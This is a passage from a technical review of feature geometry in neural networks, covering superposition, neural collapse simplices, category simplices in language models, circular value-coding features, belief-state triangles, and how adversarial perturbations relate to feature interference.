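There is less evidence for triangles, tetrahedra and antiprisms. In Shi and colleagues' review of observed geometries, all the polytopes come from toy models, and the examples from trained language models are curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions. The tests for opposite pairs would also miss these shapes. The corners of an equilateral triangle are 120 degrees apart when measured from its center, so the triangle would score only 0.25 on Sun and colleagues' measure.

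### Class directions in image classifiers

An image classifier avoids uncertainty about what the features are because its last matrix has one row per class. Each class's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before this matrix. They trained five networks at each layer width and averaged the absolute overlap over all pairs of classes. The table compares their results on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the values expected for random directions.

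| Width of the narrow layer | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

In two dimensions, a regular ten-sided polygon would also give 0.61, but so would many irregular sets that cover the plane evenly. This average therefore can't show whether the classes form that polygon.

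The result for five dimensions is more suggestive. By the Welch bound, ten directions in five dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.33, so the average can be 0.18 only if a few pairs of classes overlap strongly and most hardly overlap at all. Five mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite directions would give an average of 0.11, while an irregular tight frame would typically give about 0.28. The STL-10 networks lie between the two, and their values varied little between random seeds. They may have formed imperfect opposite pairs, but similar classes lying close together would also lower the average, and Stevinson and colleagues report that "cat" tends to be closer to "dog". The signed overlaps would distinguish between these two explanations.

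With 100 classes in 50 dimensions, the average overlap was 0.08. Opposite pairs would give 0.01 and an irregular tight frame about 0.08, so pairs cannot be the main arrangement. This matches the large toy models, whose many features had widely spread overlaps.

Ten classes in ten dimensions could have perpendicular directions, which would give an average of zero. The measured average is 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a simplex with ten corners. If the classes do form a simplex, they do so without superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions, and there is a separate reason for classifiers to form one.

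### Adversarial attacks

Researchers can also study interference through a network's behaviour. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network makes a mistake. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can change one feature's readout by making small changes to the features that interfere with it.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on their linear classifiers with a narrow middle layer. To make the network choose class $t$ instead of class $s$, the best small change to the input is proportional to

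$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by following the gradient had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the middle layer was as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements. When correlated inputs led to nearly identical arrangements, 98 percent of attacks worked on a second network, compared with 5 percent when the inputs were independent and the arrangements varied.

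Stevinson and colleagues predicted that an attack making the image classifiers label a truck ($s$) as a car ($t$) would change the score of any other class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. In one example, this attack raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 at a width of 2, 0.81 at 3, 0.59 at 5 and 0.16 at 10. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at 100.

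Some of this decline would occur in any classifier. The class scores are inner products with the activation vector, so an attack has to shift that vector in a direction that favours $t$ over $s$. A random shift that does so has an average cosine with $w_t-w_s$ of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. This makes the predictions easier to meet in narrow layers, although the measured 0.89 is still well above what a random shift would give.

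The prediction does not require a polytope, since the formula works for any set of overlapping directions. In a perfect simplex, every other class overlaps equally with $t$ and $s$, so $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ is zero and there is nothing to predict. The low correlation at a width of 10, where the average overlap is close to that of a simplex, is consistent with this. Attacks with predictable side effects are therefore evidence of uneven interference, and this test can completely miss a regular arrangement.

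Toy autoencoders lead to the same conclusion about how strong an attack can be. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A short calculation suggests why. If a perturbation of the input has length $\varepsilon$, the most it can change the readout of feature $i$, before the bias and ReLU, is

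$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{D_i}}$$

for unit-length directions, where $D_i$ is the feature dimensionality. A feature in an opposite pair and a feature in an irregular tight frame with two features per dimension both have an average $D_i$ of 1/2, so this limit is about the same for both.

The arrangement of features matters somewhat more when the model has a ReLU. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and an attack that follows the gradient of the reconstruction error. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped markedly where the features formed opposite pairs, the most common polytope. This is possibly because, when one feature of a pair is active, the other's readout is well below zero, and a small perturbation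 cannot raise it above zero. Since such pairs made the network harder to attack in this experiment than the trend would suggest, a network's vulnerability is not a sign that it contains them.

Gorton and Lewis also trained toy models on attacked inputs, which made the models more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. To look for the same effect in a real network, they compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The features of these networks are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the activations and treated lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition.

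The more robust networks had lower errors at the same number of active entries, and Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other explanation. But a robust network may discard fine detail that an attacker could exploit, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct regardless of how much its features overlap. The reconstruction error also does not measure the angles between features, so the experiment cannot show whether the features of ResNet18 form polytopes, clusters or neither.

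## Simplices, circles and other shapes that have a different cause

Trained networks can form regular shapes for several reasons other than a shortage of dimensions, and some of these shapes have exactly the same angles as those in the 2022 toy models. For example, the widest of Stevinson and colleagues' ten-class image classifiers had room for ten perpendicular class directions, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the average overlap between its classes was close to that of a simplex.

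### Class means in image classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found simplices in ordinary image classifiers. They trained three types of network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. For each of the $C$ classes, they computed the mean activation $\mu_c$ in the last layer before the class scores, then subtracted the global mean $\mu_G$.

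In this late phase of training, the activations for each class shrank towards their class mean. The centred means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approached equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approached

$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

the value for a simplex with $C$ corners. The rows of the final weight matrix converged to the same simplex, apart from its scale. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse. They define it for layers with at least as many dimensions as classes, and there are often far more. The standard version of ResNet18, which they used for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, has 512 dimensions in this layer.

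The negative cosines come from the centring, as an example with three classes shows. Suppose the class means are perpendicular, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and subtracting it leaves

$$\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right).$$

Each vector has a squared length of 2/3, and any two have an inner product of −1/3, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 and the three originally perpendicular directions now form an equilateral triangle. An autoencoder's bias can create a false triangle in the same way.

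Centring alone doesn't make the triangle equilateral. If the third mean is (0, 0, 2) instead, the centred directions are 90, 135 and 135 degrees apart. Papyan and colleagues' finding is therefore that the lengths and angles become equal. The value $-1/(C-1)$ then follows because centred vectors sum to zero.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a simplified model that helps explain why training would produce this shape. The model has no input images. Its activations are free parameters, trained along with the weights and biases so that the correct class scores 1 and the others score 0. With three classes, one perfect solution has unit weight vectors at the corners of an equilateral triangle, activations of length 2/3 in the same directions, and a bias of 1/3. The correct class scores $2/3+1/3=1$, and each wrong class scores $-1/3+1/3=0$.

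Perpendicular weight vectors and activations of length 1 also give perfect scores, without any bias. But their squared lengths add up to 6, whereas the triangle's add up to only 4 if the weights and activations have equal lengths. A penalty on squared lengths, such as weight decay, therefore favours the triangle. The triangle's total is smaller because the triangle leaves out the direction in which all three classes increase together, which doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

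This calculation gives the same answer no matter how many spare dimensions the layer has. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore regard neural collapse as distinct from superposition, despite some similarities. Three features form a triangle in the toy model because they have only two dimensions to share, whereas the classifier's triangle forms because every image belongs to exactly one class. Each corner has a feature dimensionality of 2/3 in both cases, so neither the angles nor the feature dimensionalities can be used to identify the cause.

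Predicting the next token is also a form of classification, with one class per token. But a language model usually has far more tokens than dimensions, so they can't all form one simplex. Most texts also have several plausible next tokens. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Zhao and colleagues extended neural collapse to this setting by treating next-token probabilities as soft labels, and found a similar geometry. A simplex among a few competing tokens could therefore come from the prediction task.

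### Simplices of categories in language models

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) report polytopes in the output embedding of Gemma-2B whose corners represent categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. They first whitened the embedding by subtracting the average row and rescaling the result so that the rows vary equally in every direction. They then estimated one vector for each category from the rows for the words in that category.

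If $g_w$ is the whitened row of a random word in category $w$, the direction of the category's vector is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{+}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w],$$

where $^+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. This favours directions along which the words of the category have similar values, well away from zero. The length of the vector is the average value of these words along that direction. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and included 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs.

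Park and colleagues define the polytope of a set of categories as the smallest convex shape that contains their vectors, and prove that it is a simplex for "natural" sets of categories. They use "simplex" more loosely than this report has so far, because the corners don't have to be equally far apart. Any three points that aren't on one line form a simplex in this sense, and so do any four points that aren't in one plane.

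*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes, without elaborating, that these polytopes differ from those in the toy models. Park and colleagues' definition does not require the shape to be regular. The shape is also positioned differently relative to the origin. In their theory, the vectors for mammal and bird are each the vector for animal plus a component perpendicular to it. The shared animal vector gives them a positive overlap, unless the perpendicular components cancel it. In the toy models, the corners of a triangle surround the origin and overlap negatively.

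*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes similar shapes for languages in several open models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Three Germanic languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to the direction for Germanic languages as a whole. The distances between the languages reflect how similar they are, so the corners are not all equally far apart.

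The toy features in the main experiments were independent and had no parent category, so Park and colleagues' theory of hierarchies doesn't apply directly to the toy polytopes, though they suggest that their work partly explains them. An example with made-up categories shows that the category simplices don't depend on a shortage of dimensions.

### Do category simplices arise by chance?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with five categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's output embedding with a random, untrained one.

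They explain the result with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the tokens perpendicular, so we can treat them as the six coordinate axes. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and divide the bleggs into three kinds with one token each. By Park and colleagues' definition, the vector for bleggs is the average of its tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for the first kind is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is

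$$\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,0,0,0\right),$$

which is perpendicular to the vector for bleggs, as the theory of hierarchies predicts. The three kinds form an equilateral triangle around their average, with the same coordinates as in the three-class classifier. Yet the categories mean nothing.

A real vocabulary has too many tokens for all of them to be perpendicular, but random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A few category vectors will therefore almost always be the corners of a simplex. Park and colleagues plotted the words in the space spanned by those same vectors, which can't test whether they form a simplex because they are certain to appear as corners.

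Golechha and colleagues conclude that the simplices and the perpendicular hierarchies follow trivially from whitening and high dimensionality. The criticism is convincing for the simplices but less so for the hierarchies, because Park and colleagues included a control for chance. They shuffled the rows among the words and estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent then fell to about −0.2, whereas it stayed near zero with the original rows.

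The random selection matters because it leaves some of a child's words out of the parent's sample. In a shuffled embedding, these missing words are unrelated to the parent's direction, so the child overlaps with the parent too little. In Gemma, they apparently still point partly along that direction because they share its meaning.

Other results also hold despite the criticism. Park and colleagues held out some words when estimating each category's vector. These words had about the expected value along their category's vector, but not after shuffling. Related categories, such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors only in the original embedding. Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, although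 individual word pairs varied by more than 1.

These results are evidence that Gemma represents the categories and their hierarchy, but not that the simplex is special. An earlier version of the criticism appeared as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. In a reply posted under it, Park and colleagues' side described its contribution to the simplex as a definition that gives the vectors a length. The hierarchy may come from the text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to how often words appear together.

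### Circles and features that carry a value

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the days of the week form a circle, in order, in the activations of language models, and that the months form a similar circle. If the seven days were evenly spaced, they would form a regular heptagon, which is a uniform polytope.

One possible cause is that neighbouring days or months appear together in text, as in the word autoencoder. But circles also form in networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, from data in which no two numbers are correlated. Prieto and colleagues explain them by separating two kinds of feature:

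- A presence-coding feature marks whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A linear classifier can detect it.
- A value-coding feature carries a number, such as a latitude. A linear readout can recover the number.

For example, a network that calculates with days could give day $k$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Adding days then means adding angles, which the network can do using their cosines and sines. The seven days form a regular heptagon, but the network represents only two features, a cosine and a sine, in two perpendicular dimensions. If we count features this way, there is no superposition, although treating the days as seven features would give each a dimensionality of 2/7.

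Whether the heptagon counts as superposition depends on the choice of features, as it did for the white and black shirts. If exactly one day is active at a time, that day's reading is 1 and its neighbours' readings are 0.62. A bias of −0.62 and a ReLU then leave only the active day. Seven presence features can therefore be recovered from two dimensions, which meets the definition of superposition. Choosing between the two descriptions requires knowing what the network does with the representation.

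Prieto and colleagues tested this in two small networks. One learned modular addition. The other was given two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and trained to predict the direction from one to the other, such as north-west. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two cities tended to occur together. A linear probe trained on some cities recovered the coordinates of the rest with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the cities formed a map of the country.

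They then either kept only the subspace that contained the values, replacing more than 90 percent of the dimensions with their averages, or removed just that subspace:

| Network | Accuracy before | Only the values kept | Only the values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Without the coordinates, the city network did no better than guessing among four quadrants. Its predictions therefore depend mostly on the coordinates, although the rest of the space has some effect. When only the coordinates were kept, the loss rose from 0.05 to 0.29 in the city network and from 0.0001 to 0.16 in the modular addition network.

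Prieto and colleagues designed these tasks to require values and avoid correlations. The days of the week in a language model are harder to classify because they occur together in text and the model may also calculate with them. Engels and colleagues found that changing the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This supports value coding, but word co-occurrence could have formed the circles before the models learned to use them.

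### Triangles of beliefs

A triangle can also represent probabilities. Suppose a hidden process is always in one of three states, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces. The observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The best predictor of the next symbol updates this point after each symbol it sees.

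In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict symbols from such a process. They then fitted a linear map from its activations to an ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal pattern that those beliefs form inside the triangle.

The outer triangle is not evidence of anything the network learned, because the fit used points in that triangle as targets. The fractal is much better evidence, because a linear map could recover it only if the network tracked the beliefs. Superposition isn't needed to explain either shape, since three probabilities that add up to 1 contain only two independent numbers, which fit into two dimensions without interference. With four hidden states, the same argument gives a tetrahedron in three dimensions.

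### Polygons of training examples

The corners of a polygon may be training examples instead of features, as in the small-data experiment by Henighan and colleagues. Each input had on average 10 active features out of 10,000, so only about one pair of inputs in a hundred shared an active feature. The inputs were so nearly perpendicular, and Henighan and colleagues rescaled them to the same length. A small set of such inputs is much like a set of equally important features with exactly one active at a time.

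The formula for feature dimensionality also measures how much of a dimension each example gets when the examples' hidden vectors replace the feature directions. In a two-dimensional hidden layer, $T$ examples arranged in a regular polygon each have a dimensionality of $2/T$, so five examples each have 2/5, the same value as features in a pentagon.

Unlike a simplex in a classifier with spare dimensions, this polygon comes from superposition. The layer stores more recoverable items than it has dimensions, though the items are memorised examples, not general features.

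Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, found that training examples and features can share a polygon. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four features, in place of a fifth. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and no features. He also found that networks learned general features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the training data, although this rule was less accurate with more hidden dimensions.

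Language models train on far more data than these networks, but their training text also contains repeated passages and rare features. Memorised examples are easier to check for than features because researchers know the training examples. Chris Olah tried a modified version of the measure on a network with 512 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. A few examples had dimensionalities almost 100 times the typical value, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. This suggests memorisation, though Olah called the result far from conclusive, and it doesn't show that the examples formed a polygon.

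### Does superposition explain where features are?

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Jake Mendel, Apollo Research) argues that the positions of features contain information that superposition does not explain. If a perfect autoencoder found every feature of a language model and described it in words, someone could use the list to build a new activation space with the same features active on the same inputs, but with the feature directions placed at random, nearly perpendicular to each other. The days of the week would no longer form a circle, and a network that used the circle for calculations could not use the new space in the same way.

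Mendel sees further evidence in two-dimensional maps of dictionary entries, where related features lie close together in elaborate patterns. He argues that such a map should look like a random mess if the list of features explained everything important. He also mentions that features split in larger dictionaries.

Mendel allows for a more sophisticated version of superposition in which correlations between features determine their positions. Prieto and colleagues' experiments support this version for some of the structure. Correlations in ordinary text were enough to produce clusters and an ordered circle of months in a network where nothing else would have arranged words by meaning. Mendel's main point about the days is that they are in order, not merely close together, and correlations between neighbouring days can explain that too.

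This answer doesn't cover value-coding features. The circle for modular addition and the map of cities formed without correlations, and the networks needed the features arranged this way to do their tasks. Prieto and colleagues agree with Mendel that something other than superposition explains the geometry in such cases. It is unknown how much of the structure in a language model is of this kind.

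Mendel also questions whether superposition is the right starting point. Suppose the activation space arranged sentences by meaning, so that a sentence about a blue boat lay near sentences about boats and sentences about blue things. An autoencoder could then find "boat" and "blue" as features just because the sentences form clusters, even though the model did not build the arrangement from those features. Mendel presents this thought experiment as one of several possibilities. Another is that no general theory exists and each circle or tetrahedron needs its own explanation.

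### Controls that could separate the causes

Counting dimensions can rule out superposition as the cause. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features to represent, as in most classifiers that show neural collapse, the features don't need to share dimensions. Training the same network with a wider layer is a more direct test. In the 12-feature experiment, widening the layer changed the circle into opposite pairs and then into perpendicular directions. A classifier's simplex should remain as the layer widens, because weight decay favours it at any sufficient width. A circle that the network needs for arithmetic should also remain.

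Widening the layer is unlikely to work as a control in a language model. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the dimensions of their 400-feature network, it stored twice as many features. A wider layer can therefore keep its opposite pairs as long as there are features it has not yet stored. The pairs would have to separate only once every feature had its own dimension, and nobody knows how wide a language model would need to be for that.

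Co-occurrence is easier to measure, provided that researchers label the inputs directly instead of relying on the autoencoder's activations. Three sparse, independent features are usually all absent and occasionally occur together, whereas exactly one of three classes is always present. If neighbours on a circle occur together more often than distant members, correlation may cause the circle. Training a small model on text with these correlations removed would show whether they are necessary for the circle to form.

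If the corners of a polygon are memorised examples, the polygon should change when the network trains on a fresh sample from the same source. Corners that represent features should still represent the same features, even if the whole shape rotates.

Ablation can test what the network uses a shape for. Prieto and colleagues keep or remove the subspace that contains the shape, and it would be useful to also remove a random subspace of the same size for comparison. High accuracy with only the shape's subspace shows that it contains what the task needs, but a subspace full of overlapping presence features could pass the same test. Testing intermediate points could help distinguish such features from a value represented by the shape. If a model represents the time of day as a value on a circle, moving the activation halfway between the points for three and four o'clock should make it calculate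 with half past three. There is no reason to expect this if the hours are separate features that share a plane.
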